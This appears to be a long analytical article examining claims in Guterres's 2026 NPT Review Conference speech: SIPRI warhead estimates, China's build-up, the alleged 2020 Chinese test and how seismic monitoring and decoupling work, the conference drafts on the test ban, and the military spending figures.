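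The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's inventory peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. It has fallen by more than four-fifths since then, mostly because Washington and Moscow retired and dismantled weapons after the cold war. Guterres used to describe this trend himself. According to Kazinform, he said on the UN's day for the elimination of nuclear weapons in 2021 that the total had been falling for decades, though some 14,000 weapons remained.

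The usable stockpile stopped falling several years before Guterres's 2026 speech. In June 2021 Kristensen, presenting that year's SIPRI estimates, said the number of warheads in military stockpiles appeared to be increasing again. SIPRI's later yearbooks put the stockpile at 9,576 in January 2023, 9,585 in January 2024 and 9,614 in January 2025. These increases are so small that the stockpile is better described as no longer falling than as rising. The Russian reassessment accounts for most of the jump in the estimate to 9,745 in January 2026.

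SIPRI's published total did rise by 120, from 12,121 warheads in January 2024 to 12,241 in January 2025. China's arsenal grew by about 100 in that time. But SIPRI also raised its estimate of retired American warheads from 1,336 to 1,477, although the American stockpile had hardly changed. The additional 141 were old weapons that SIPRI had previously assumed to be gone. SIPRI cautions that each year's figures replace all earlier ones, which is a reason not to read a trend from one yearbook to the next. It is impossible to know whether Guterres or his staff compared the two yearbooks before his April 2026 warning.

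SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), the press release that was current when Guterres spoke, could also have suggested his wording. In it Kristensen said that the era of reductions "is coming to an end" and described "a clear trend of growing nuclear arsenals". The release's own text only forecast that the yearly fall in the total was "likely to be reversed in the coming years", whereas Guterres spoke as though the reversal had already happened.

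### How outsiders count warheads

Nobody outside a government can see its warheads, so researchers estimate the number, usually starting with launchers. Satellite images show silos, submarines, airfields and the garages of mobile missiles, while test flights and official statements indicate how many warheads each missile can carry. Multiplying the number of missiles by the warheads each can carry gives a maximum. Researchers then adjust it for submarines in dry dock, missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could, and weapons that may have a conventional role instead.

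Kristensen and Korda's estimate for China depends heavily on these adjustments. They assume one warhead per nuclear launcher for most types of missile, five for one older silo-based missile and three for a newer mobile one. They assign a nuclear role to a third of China's roughly 300 launchers for the DF-26, a medium-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. They count 320 silos for the DF-31B missile but only 150 warheads for them. Adding bombers, submarines and a small reserve brings the total to 620. The total would be 790 if all 320 silos had a warhead, and 990 if every DF-26 launcher had one too.

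Satellite images are much better evidence that a country could deploy nuclear warheads than that it has done so. Images show that two of India's newest missile submarines are 16 to 18 metres longer than the earlier pair and have eight missile tubes instead of four. This shows how many missiles the boats can carry, but not whether India has built warheads for them. Images of a depot in central Belarus show new fences, guarded garages and air defences of the sort found at nuclear storage sites, but they have not established whether any Russian warheads are inside.

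Researchers can also estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has made, which limits how many warheads it can build. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, contributes these estimates to the yearbook, with wide margins of error. It estimates that Russia has 672 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, give or take 120. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in such material as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. By that measure, 120 tonnes would be enough for more than 4,000 weapons, so researchers cannot use this method to tell whether Russia has 4,300 warheads or 4,600.

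Estimating warheads from fissile material is more useful for small and secretive arsenals. North Korea has published no warhead count, and Kristensen and Korda estimate from its fissile material that it could build at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled about 60. But independent estimates of its highly enriched uranium range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms, because outsiders know of one enrichment plant and suspect there are others. The estimate of 90 warheads for Israel is based on the output of one old reactor, on aircraft and missiles that might have a nuclear role, and on occasional remarks by officials.

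Official declarations are the best check on these figures, and governments publish fewer of them each year. Britain stopped publishing the size of its stockpile in 2021. France, which had said in 2020 that it had fewer than 300 weapons, announced in March 2026 that it would no longer disclose the number. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium after 2016. The New START data exchanges have ended. In the United States, the first Trump administration stopped publishing how many warheads the country dismantled each year. When the Biden administration released the missing figures, they showed far fewer dismantlements than researchers had assumed, with only 184 in 2020.

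The missing dismantlement figures matter for Guterres's claim because the number of retired warheads determines whether the total is rising or falling. An error of a few dozen a year in the dismantling rate could turn a small fall into a small rise. The fall was 54 warheads in SIPRI's latest figures, or about 134 after allowing for the French warheads.

### China's build-up

China added the most warheads in 2025, excluding countries whose increases mainly reflect revised estimates, but its arsenal grew much more slowly than before. In 2025, SIPRI estimated that China had added about 100 warheads a year since 2023. A year later, SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal was only 20 warheads higher.

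The Pentagon's figures are similar. In its December 2025 report to Congress, it put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and noted that production had slowed, but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. Kristensen and Korda take some of their information about China from the Pentagon's reports, including how many of its silos contain missiles, so an error in American intelligence could affect both estimates.

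China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030, which means returning to its earlier, faster pace. It has room to deploy them, as it already has more land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. SIPRI's 2026 press release says that China had loaded "hundreds of missiles" into its three large silo fields in the north by January, while the yearbook chapter, citing the Pentagon, says more than 100. There is no public evidence that any of these missiles carries a nuclear warhead. China is also finishing 30 silos in mountainous areas in the east, and it could probably put multiple warheads on more of its missiles than it has so far.

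China's supply of plutonium may limit its arsenal more than its supply of launchers. The fissile materials panel estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes available for weapons, give or take 0.6, and that it stopped making plutonium for its military in 1991. Spread over 620 warheads, that is about 4.7 kilograms each, compared with about 6 in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. With 1,000 warheads the average would fall to 2.9 kilograms, so China would need designs that use very little plutonium or a new source of it, perhaps its civilian reactors. China could still reach the forecast of 1,000, but the number of silos is not enough to show that it will.

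### The smaller arsenals

North Korea's stockpile grew by a fifth in 2025, from about 50 warheads to about 60, the fastest rate of any country. In 2025, SIPRI estimated that North Korea had enough material for up to 40 more warheads, and in 2026 that it had enough for at least 30 more. Added to the existing warheads, both estimates give a potential total of about 90. North Korea therefore seems to have turned existing material into weapons, although SIPRI thinks it is also speeding up production of new material. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, has called for a "limitless" expansion.

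India's stockpile rose from 180 to 190 warheads. India is also building missiles that can reach all of China and has tested one that can carry several warheads. Pakistan's stockpile stayed at about 170, though the country continues to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons and is developing new missiles to carry them. SIPRI expects Pakistan's arsenal to grow over the next decade but notes that forecasts vary considerably. Israel's stockpile also appears unchanged. Israel has been building something at its nuclear site near Dimona, possibly a replacement for the early-1960s reactor there.

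Britain and France did not add usable warheads in 2025, but both intend to. In 2010 the British government promised to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised that limit to 260. SIPRI still puts the stockpile at about 225, so Britain could add up to about 35 warheads under its present policy. President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026. He did not say how large it would be, and since France will no longer publish its total, outsiders may have to infer the increase from new equipment. France plans to base two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft at Luxeuil, in eastern France, by 2035, which will probably double the number of such aircraft it has.

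### Russia and the United States

Russia and the United States have about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, so any large change in the world stockpile in the next few years would have to involve at least one of them. Both are replacing nearly all of their nuclear weapons systems, but this does not necessarily increase the number of warheads, because new weapons often replace old ones. The United States completed its first B61-13, a new high-yield bomb, in 2025. It will build these bombs partly from the warheads of an older type, so they add little or nothing to the stockpile.

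The US Navy is developing a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, which Kristensen and Korda think could bring the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996. That will depend on which warhead the government chooses. Officials had expected to decide in 2025 but had announced nothing by January 2026. The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles and the country's first completely new design since the cold war, is not due until the mid-2030s.

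The number of deployed warheads would change sooner. Russia's long-range missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, partly because New START limited them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has about 200 warheads in storage for its land-based missiles and 224 for its submarine missiles. Loading all of them would add some 420 deployed warheads without increasing Russia's total. Loading the American reserve would likewise increase the number deployed but not the total. A race to load missiles could therefore make the world more dangerous without changing the stockpile or the total number of warheads.

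Russia also lost some capacity in 2025, when Ukrainian drones damaged several of its long-range bombers, leaving about 60 of 67. SIPRI lowered its count of the aircraft, but losing bombers does not destroy the warheads assigned to them, most of which are stored elsewhere.

### When the total will start to rise

The total rises when a country builds a warhead and falls when it dismantles one. Retiring a warhead doesn't change the total, because it only moves the weapon to another column of the table. SIPRI expects the long fall to reverse "in the coming years", since the United States and Russia are dismantling fewer warheads each year while the deployment of new weapons is accelerating.

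SIPRI made the same forecast in almost the same words in 2025, and the total then fell again. Its estimates suggest that a rise would have to come mainly from slower dismantling. Russia and the United States dismantled about 265 warheads in 2025, by SIPRI's estimates, while China, India and North Korea together added 40. Even if China went back to adding 100 a year and India and North Korea kept up their present pace, the three would add 120 a year, less than half the number dismantled in 2025. Britain and France could add a few dozen more over several years. The total would start to rise only if dismantling also fell by about half, or if Russia or the United States began to build many additional warheads.

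The United States and Russia have about 2,360 retired warheads left to dismantle. At the 2025 dismantlement rate, these would run out in about nine years, and after that the total number of warheads could fall only if one of the two countries retired more weapons from its usable stockpile. Neither has announced plans for large cuts. The present decline therefore comes mostly from decisions governments made years ago, and it is weak evidence that anyone is disarming now.

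The best defence of Guterres's sentence is that the usable stockpile is the number that matters, and he was right about that number. Warheads waiting to be dismantled don't deter or threaten anyone, so counting them can hide a build-up. If a country finished dismantling 100 old warheads in the same year that it deployed 50 new ones, few people would say that it was disarming.

But retired warheads can return to service. SIPRI's count of 225 British warheads includes some that had been retired but not yet dismantled, and it thinks Britain will probably bring them back into service to reach its new level. The United States may be keeping another 340 warheads outside its stockpile to use in making a replacement for an older type. Dismantling warheads makes such returns harder, so a falling total has some value even when the stockpile is growing. The total also matters to a conference on the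 NPT because the treaty aims at the elimination of nuclear arsenals, and a retired warhead that is still intact has not been eliminated.

### A more accurate wording

Guterres had put the point better seven months earlier, when he listed "growing stockpiles" among the causes of nuclear danger in his September 2025 message, *'Nuclear Weapons Deliver Only Annihilation, Not Security', Stresses Secretary-General, Marking International Day*. The phrase is accurate if "stockpiles" has its technical meaning.

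In September 2026, five months after the Review Conference opened, Guterres seemed to say that nuclear arsenals were both shrinking and growing. Xinhua paraphrased him as saying that maintaining the "decades-old reduction in global arsenals" was essential to prevent another arms race. It also reported his warning that states were expanding and modernising their arsenals, as did Anadolu's *Guterres'ten, nükleer silah kullanımını önlemek için diyaloğa geri dönme çağrısı*. The first remark implies that the reduction has not ended, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in April unless he was talking about two different counts. Both statements can be true because the total number of warheads is still falling while several countries are enlarging their usable forces.

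SIPRI's figures support the April sentence only for usable nuclear warheads, whose number is rising slowly after decades of decline. The total, including retired weapons, is still falling, though it may soon stop. "For the first time in decades" is fair if it refers to a change that began around 2020 rather than in 2026.

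## What a return to nuclear testing would mean

Guterres told the conference that nuclear testing was "back on the table". As of early December 2026, no country had openly set off a nuclear explosion since North Korea did on 3 September 2017. But Trump ordered American tests in October 2025, Russia's defence minister responded by proposing to prepare for Russian ones, and in February 2026 Washington accused China of holding a secret test in 2020. These disputes are hard to follow partly because officials use "testing" for several activities, only some of which involve a nuclear explosion.

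### What counts as a test

A full explosive test sets off a nuclear device to find out whether it works and how much energy it releases, which is called its yield. Scientists express yield as the equivalent in tonnes or kilotons (thousands of tonnes) of the explosive TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Washington think tank CSIS.

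Some nuclear explosions are far smaller, because the chain reaction starts but releases little energy. One purpose of such tests is to check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off just one of the conventional charges inside it. The yield can be higher than expected. In December 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C reached the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, and people had to leave large parts of the test area.

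In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress a small amount of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States does this in tunnels at its old test site in Nevada. In *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for the American radio network NPR that US weapons scientists combine such experiments with supercomputer simulations to check that warheads would still work. A flight test launches a missile without a live nuclear warhead to check whether the missile works.

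### The zero-yield standard

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes, but its text does not define an explosion. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", which means no experiment may produce a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a supercritical reaction, each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split, so the reaction grows, while in a subcritical one it dies out. "Zero" is slightly misleading, because subcritical experiments also split some atoms and release a little energy.

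During the negotiations, some of the nuclear-weapon states wanted to keep the right to very small explosions, but they gave this up. In March 1996 China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, said that the treaty would ban test explosions "without any threshold". The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) quotes him and argues that the other four nuclear-weapon states took the same position, so there is nothing left to renegotiate. Rodgers and Bermudez disagree, saying that governments never agreed on a definition and that the line between a subcritical experiment and a self-sustaining reaction is hard to draw in practice. At the Review Conference, the United States asked the nuclear-weapon states to clarify what their promises not to test cover, and proposed that the five form a working group to do this.

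The Association makes the better case about what the five governments promised. But their agreement does not help an outsider tell whether a particular experiment in a tunnel violated it. A more precise definition would not help much either, unless someone could take measurements at the site.

### A treaty that has not come into force

In February 2026 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to Robert Floyd (2026), head of the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring system. Kommersant reported in September that a 179th country had ratified. The treaty can come into force only when all 44 countries listed in one of its annexes have ratified it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and remains a signatory, but it revoked its ratification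 in 2023, saying that this put it on the same footing as the United States.

| State | Last acknowledged explosive test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | October 1990, as the Soviet Union | signed, ratification revoked |
| United Kingdom | November 1991 | ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | signed, not ratified |
| France | January 1996 | ratified |
| China | July 1996 | signed, not ratified |
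| India | May 1998 | not signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | not signed |
| North Korea | September 2017 | not signed |
| Israel | none | signed, not ratified |

A moratorium, which is a government's own promise not to test, restrains most of these countries. The signatories also have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it takes effect. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states declared that a nuclear test explosion would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). However, a government can end this duty by making clear that it no longer intends to join the treaty.

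The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been effective for a treaty that is not in force. According to *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), there were more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years after the first test in 1945, or about one every nine days. Countries have announced fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since the treaty opened for signature.

### Trump's order and Russia's reply

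On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He said the process would begin immediately. Russia had just announced successful tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion.

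In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast recorded in the following days, Lewis and Stein (2025) could not work out what the order meant. The Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads, so Trump might have been talking about flight tests, but the United States already holds those regularly. Vice President JD Vance said that the arsenal sometimes needed testing to make sure it worked, then added that "we know that it does work properly". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "resuming testing" together with the Energy Department. Neither said whether the tests would involve a nuclear explosion. On 2 November, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said they would not.

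The official explanation changed in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese "yield-producing nuclear tests" that broke their moratoriums. The United Nations published the speech in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026). If "equal basis" means this, Trump was asking for nuclear explosions, but probably very small ones, like those Washington believes Russia and China have held.

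Russia had responded to the original order within a week. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov proposed preparing for nuclear tests and said that the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya could host one at short notice. Putin did not order a test, but he asked officials for proposals on whether to start preparing. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) sees this exchange as a warning of how a chain of tests might begin. Supporters of the CTBT had long hoped that American ratification would lead one country after another to ratify, but an American test could lead other countries to test instead.

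### How the monitoring system detects an explosion

The CTBTO's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 were certified and operating in February 2026. They use four methods:

- Seismic stations, of which the plan includes 170, record vibrations in the ground.
- Eleven hydroacoustic stations listen for sound travelling through the oceans.
- Sixty infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air, which a blast above ground or near the surface produces.
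- Eighty radionuclide stations, supported by 16 laboratories, sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

Seismic stations usually provide the first evidence of an underground test. An explosion pushes outwards on the rock in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves and comparatively weak shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. A computer registers a signal when the ground's recent movement is large compared with the background noise just before it. Software at the data centre in Vienna then looks for signals at different stations that could have come from the same event, and analysts check the results. The arrival times show where the event happened, and the size of the waves gives its magnitude.

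Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that it was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gases from a test can show that, but they may never reach the surface if the explosion is deep enough and the rock has few cracks. Under the test-ban treaty, the member states, not the CTBTO, decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

On the day of Trump's order, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) said that the monitoring system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere". That claim was too strong, and by February Floyd was giving a detection threshold of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Every test that North Korea has announced was large enough to detect. The CTBTO's data centre put the smallest, in 2006, at magnitude 4.08 (*Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground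 nuclear tests*, 2021).

The detection threshold varies from place to place, and scientists can lower it by comparing new signals with recordings of earlier events at the same spot. In a 2020 report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), two experts at an American weapons laboratory thought this could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites.

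### Muffling a blast

A country can also try to weaken the signal by exploding the device in the middle of a large cavity, which is called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries much of the shock away as seismic waves. In a cavity, the pressure on the walls is much lower, so the waves are weaker. The United States tried decoupling in a salt dome in Mississippi in 1966.

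The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Seismologists have fitted a simple formula to Soviet tests in hard rock in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. An ordinary one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45, because log Y is zero. The best decoupling on record, in salt, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. One kiloton would then look like about 14 tonnes, with a magnitude of 4.45 − 0.75 × log 70, or about 3.07. An ordinary 500-tonne explosion, at the monitoring system's threshold, would register about 4.2. A country could therefore use decoupling to bring an easily detectable test well below the threshold.

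Hiding a test in a cavity is much harder in practice than the arithmetic suggests. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the cavity were a sphere, the country would have to dig out more than 33,000 cubic metres of rock and dispose of it without attracting attention. Hard rock also muffles an explosion less than salt does. Liang reports that the US National Academies of Sciences put the reduction in hard rock at a factor of 20 to 40, and Kitov reports that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities have achieved a factor of only about 5 to 10. Hot gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. The planners cannot know in advance exactly how well the cavity will work, and they risk exposure if they misjudge it.

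### The alleged Chinese test

In his February speech DiNanno said that China had held a "yield producing" nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing for tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tonnes. In 2019 the State Department had reported that China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but it did not accuse China of breaking its commitments. DiNanno's speech was the first direct accusation of that kind.

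The Chinese foreign ministry called the US accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. China has also urged the other nuclear-weapon states to renew their testing moratoriums.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the American official who later spoke at the Review Conference, gave the first public evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than "a singular explosion". He would not say how large he thought the explosion was, or whether he had intelligence beyond the seismic data.

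The CTBTO's two statements can both be true, because a station can record a signal too weak for anyone to identify. On 6 February, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that the system had found no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date in question. Eleven days later he said that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. He said that both were far below the system's threshold and that the data could not show with confidence what had caused them.

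NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that watches for nuclear tests, reached a similar conclusion. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be after an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. According to Osugi, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation and estimated a yield of 3 to 15 tonnes if the events were ordinary explosions.

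The formula used above gives a similar figure. Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes with no decoupling. If China had muffled the blast by a factor of 20 to 40, as it might in hard rock, the true yield would be roughly 110 to 220 tonnes. With the record factor of 70, it would be almost 380 tonnes. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so these yields are rough. A hidden test of a few hundred tonnes could have produced this signal, but so could a small earthquake or a few tonnes of chemical explosive.

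China's known underground tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, as Liang notes, so the lower range is the better guide unless China has built a cavity in thick salt. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, think the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

The location is another weakness in the American case. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are more than 100 kilometres from the test site, by Osugi's estimate, and almost 60 kilometres from each other. An explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two tremors in quick succession, as Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains, but both would come from the same place. Signals this weak cannot be located precisely, so the distances do not rule out a test, but the public data do not tie the events to Lop Nur.

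Other searches have not settled the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes, but China could have used another part of the site or left nothing visible from above. Kitov reprocessed the monitoring system's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method and found 30 possible events in the wider region, 12 of them on the day of the alleged test. Most occurred during working hours and at places with known activity, which suggests mining. He did not identify any of them as a nuclear test. The CTBTO's official bulletin lists one event in the region that day, with a magnitude of about 3.9, which he considered too strong to be the hidden test.

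Nobody has announced finding radioactive material from a test. American aircraft that sample the air might have collected some, and the United States may hold intercepted messages or other secret evidence. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely had detailed recordings from their own dense network, and suggested encouraging China to share them. The public evidence is compatible with a very small Chinese test, but it falls well short of supporting Yeaw's near-certainty.

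If the CTBT were in force, the United States could request an inspection near the source of the tremors and seek an explanation from China through the CTBTO. Under the treaty's confidence-building provisions, countries would also give notice of chemical explosions larger than 300 tonnes. None of these measures is available yet, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. Even if an inspection were possible in 2026, inspectors would be looking for traces of an event from six years earlier.

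### The explosion in Nevada

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a non-nuclear explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada test site to study how to detect a decoupled test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, used chemical explosives and radioactive tracers. Seismometers, infrasound sensors, air samplers and other instruments recorded the results, according to NNSA (2026). The agency compared decoupling to a stealth aircraft, which appears smaller on radar than it is, and cited the alleged Chinese test as the kind of explosion it wanted to detect.

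No explosive nuclear test has followed. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in a speech on 10 September, published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. A month later the association repeated that no state was openly violating the test-ban treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations against China and Russia. Neither government has announced a test since. A large explosion would almost certainly have been detected, so the remaining doubt is about very small ones.

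Without the NNSA's explanation, an outside observer would have had trouble telling the Nevada explosion from preparations for a nuclear test. The agency's announcement did not give the size of the charge. China and Russia have to take the American account largely on trust, much as the United States would have to trust a Chinese explanation of activity at Lop Nur.

In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that American, Russian and Chinese experts could reduce this problem by bringing radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments and confirming that no chain reaction had taken place. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pressing China for a related arrangement, in which the two countries would visit each other's nuclear sites.

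### Would testing help the United States?

Supporters of testing have two main arguments. One is that a president might want proof that the warheads work, since existing ones are aging and the United States is developing a new one for its submarine missiles. Simulations depend on data from old explosions and may be less trustworthy for a design unlike any tested before.

The other argument is about parity. If Russia and China are secretly testing, they are gaining knowledge that the United States is giving up. "We're not going to play on a nonlevel field anymore," Yeaw said in February. He also argued that countries would not risk secret tests unless they expected a significant benefit.

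How much a country would gain from testing depends on the yield. The National Academies report, as Liang summarises it, found that an experiment barely above the zero-yield line could help a country address safety, resolve some problems in computer models and check certain simple designs. Tests of up to 100 tonnes could help it develop simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 tonnes and one kiloton could help it improve its designs and prove that compact weapons work. China might want this knowledge to fit several warheads on one missile or to build smaller weapons for a regional war.

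The United States needs testing much less than China does. It has held over a thousand tests and China only about 45, according to most counts, so Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each new explosion than American ones would. The experts in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and get a chance to catch up. Vance has also said that the existing weapons work, which weakens the case for an urgent test.

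The ban on nuclear testing is useful to the United States even if some violations go undetected. Supporters of parity can argue that American restraint does not stop China and Russia from testing, since they may be doing so already. But any secret tests are limited to small yields, require expensive cavities and produce results that are hard to interpret. An open American test would give both countries a reason to stop hiding, and they could then hold larger explosions, from which they would learn more.

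This also counts against a compromise that Rodgers and Bermudez suggest. They oppose a return to full-scale testing, but say that if the administration insists on testing, the major powers could permit explosions below about 500 tonnes and monitor them openly. That would reduce the suspicion, but it would also allow much of the work that the National Academies thought useful for improving weapons, and China has more of that work left to do. Mutual visits to test sites would address the suspicion with fewer drawbacks.

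### What the conference drafts said

Support for the CTBT survived in the Review Conference's final draft despite American efforts to remove it, Flatoff and Kimball reported. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, reported that the draft's language on the norm against testing was deleted. The successive texts confirm both accounts, which describe different passages.

The first draft, circulated on 6 May, had four paragraphs on the treaty, the moratoriums and the dangers of renewed testing. Two days later, an American delegate called parts of them "problematic". She wanted the conference to focus more on restoring confidence in the moratoriums and detecting smaller explosions, and less on bringing the CTBT into force.

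The revised draft of 13 May went further in support of the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, the draft added a line to the preamble on the need to "uphold and strengthen the norm against nuclear testing", along with praise for the monitoring system. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to develop new measures to restore confidence in their moratoriums, close to what the American delegate had requested. Russia objected the next day that the word "norm" was too "abstract".

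The line on the norm was dropped, probably on 21 May, when the conference president, as Elbahtimy reported, cut the preamble from 19 clauses to 7. Rauf says that Russia demanded the line's removal, and also blames unnamed states that wanted to keep the question of testing open. But the final draft stressed the need for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the CTBT and to maintain their moratoriums "against all nuclear test explosions", according to Flatoff and Kimball. It also commended the monitoring system.

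The loss matters somewhat because a norm applies to every country, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed the treaty, whereas a moratorium is a promise that a single government makes and can withdraw. But Rauf goes too far when he calls the deletion a "permission structure" for new tests, since the same draft included an instruction to the nuclear-weapon states not to hold any. The conference never adopted the text, so neither the deletion nor that instruction has any formal effect.

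In a joint statement on test monitoring on 21 May, the United States, France and Britain also supported better detection of tests "of any yield" and said the aim was for nuclear-weapon states to keep to a zero-yield standard. This is hard to reconcile with DiNanno's explanation of Trump's order, because an American explosion as small as the one China allegedly carried out in 2020 would break that standard.

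## What the military spending figure measures

Guterres told the Review Conference that the world's military spending had "soared to $2.7 trillion last year", but that was the figure for 2024, not 2025. On the day he spoke, SIPRI (2026) published its estimate for 2025, which was $2.887 trillion. This is nearly $190 billion more than the figure he gave, so using it would have strengthened his case. However, most military spending has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so it is less clear what the total can show about nuclear danger.

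### Where the $2.7 trillion came from

The figure comes from a SIPRI estimate published in April 2025. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (Liang, Tian et al., 2025) put world military spending for 2024 at $2,718 billion. Guterres's UN report, *The Security We Need* (2025), rounded this to $2.7 trillion. It said this equaled the gross domestic product (GDP) of all African countries and was almost 13 times the development aid that wealthy donors gave in 2024. Guterres repeated both comparisons in his April 2026 speech.

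In September 2025, Guterres gave the same sum in *World's $2.7 Trillion Military Spending Dwarfs Investment in Peace* and correctly dated it to 2024. In his April 2026 warning he dated it to "last year", and Lennon wrote that spending had reached $2.7 trillion in 2025. The most likely explanation is that a speechwriter reused the report's lines, since SIPRI published its new total only on the day of the warning. The word "soared" also fits 2024 better than 2025. SIPRI (2025) reported that spending grew 9.4 per cent after inflation in 2024, the steepest rise since at least the end of the cold war. Growth in 2025 was 2.9 per cent, the slowest since 2021.

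The comparison with aid was further out of date than the spending figure. The UN report divided military spending by the $212.1 billion that members of the Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly wealthy donor countries, gave in 2024, which produced a ratio of 12.8. In the speech this aid became "all development aid globally", although the figure leaves out donors that do not belong to the committee. OECD's *Preliminary Official Development Assistance Levels in 2025* (2026), published 18 days before the speech, put aid from the committee's members and associates at $174.3 billion in 2025. It described the fall of 23.1 per cent in real terms as the largest on record.

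With 2025 figures for both, military spending was 16.6 times aid. Most of the increase from 12.8 comes from cuts in aid, because the old military total would have been 15.6 times the new aid figure. SIPRI reports that Britain cut its aid budget to help pay for its military plans.

The comparison with Africa may still roughly hold. If Africa's GDP matched military spending in 2024, it would have had to grow by about 6 per cent in dollar terms to do so again in 2025.

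### What SIPRI counts

SIPRI tries to count everything a government spends on its current military forces and activities. This includes spending on the armed forces, the defence ministry, other agencies working on defence projects, military space programmes, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. It covers salaries and pensions, fuel and maintenance, weapons, construction and research. SIPRI leaves out civil defence, veterans' benefits and the cost of destroying weapons, so dismantling old nuclear warheads should not add to the total.

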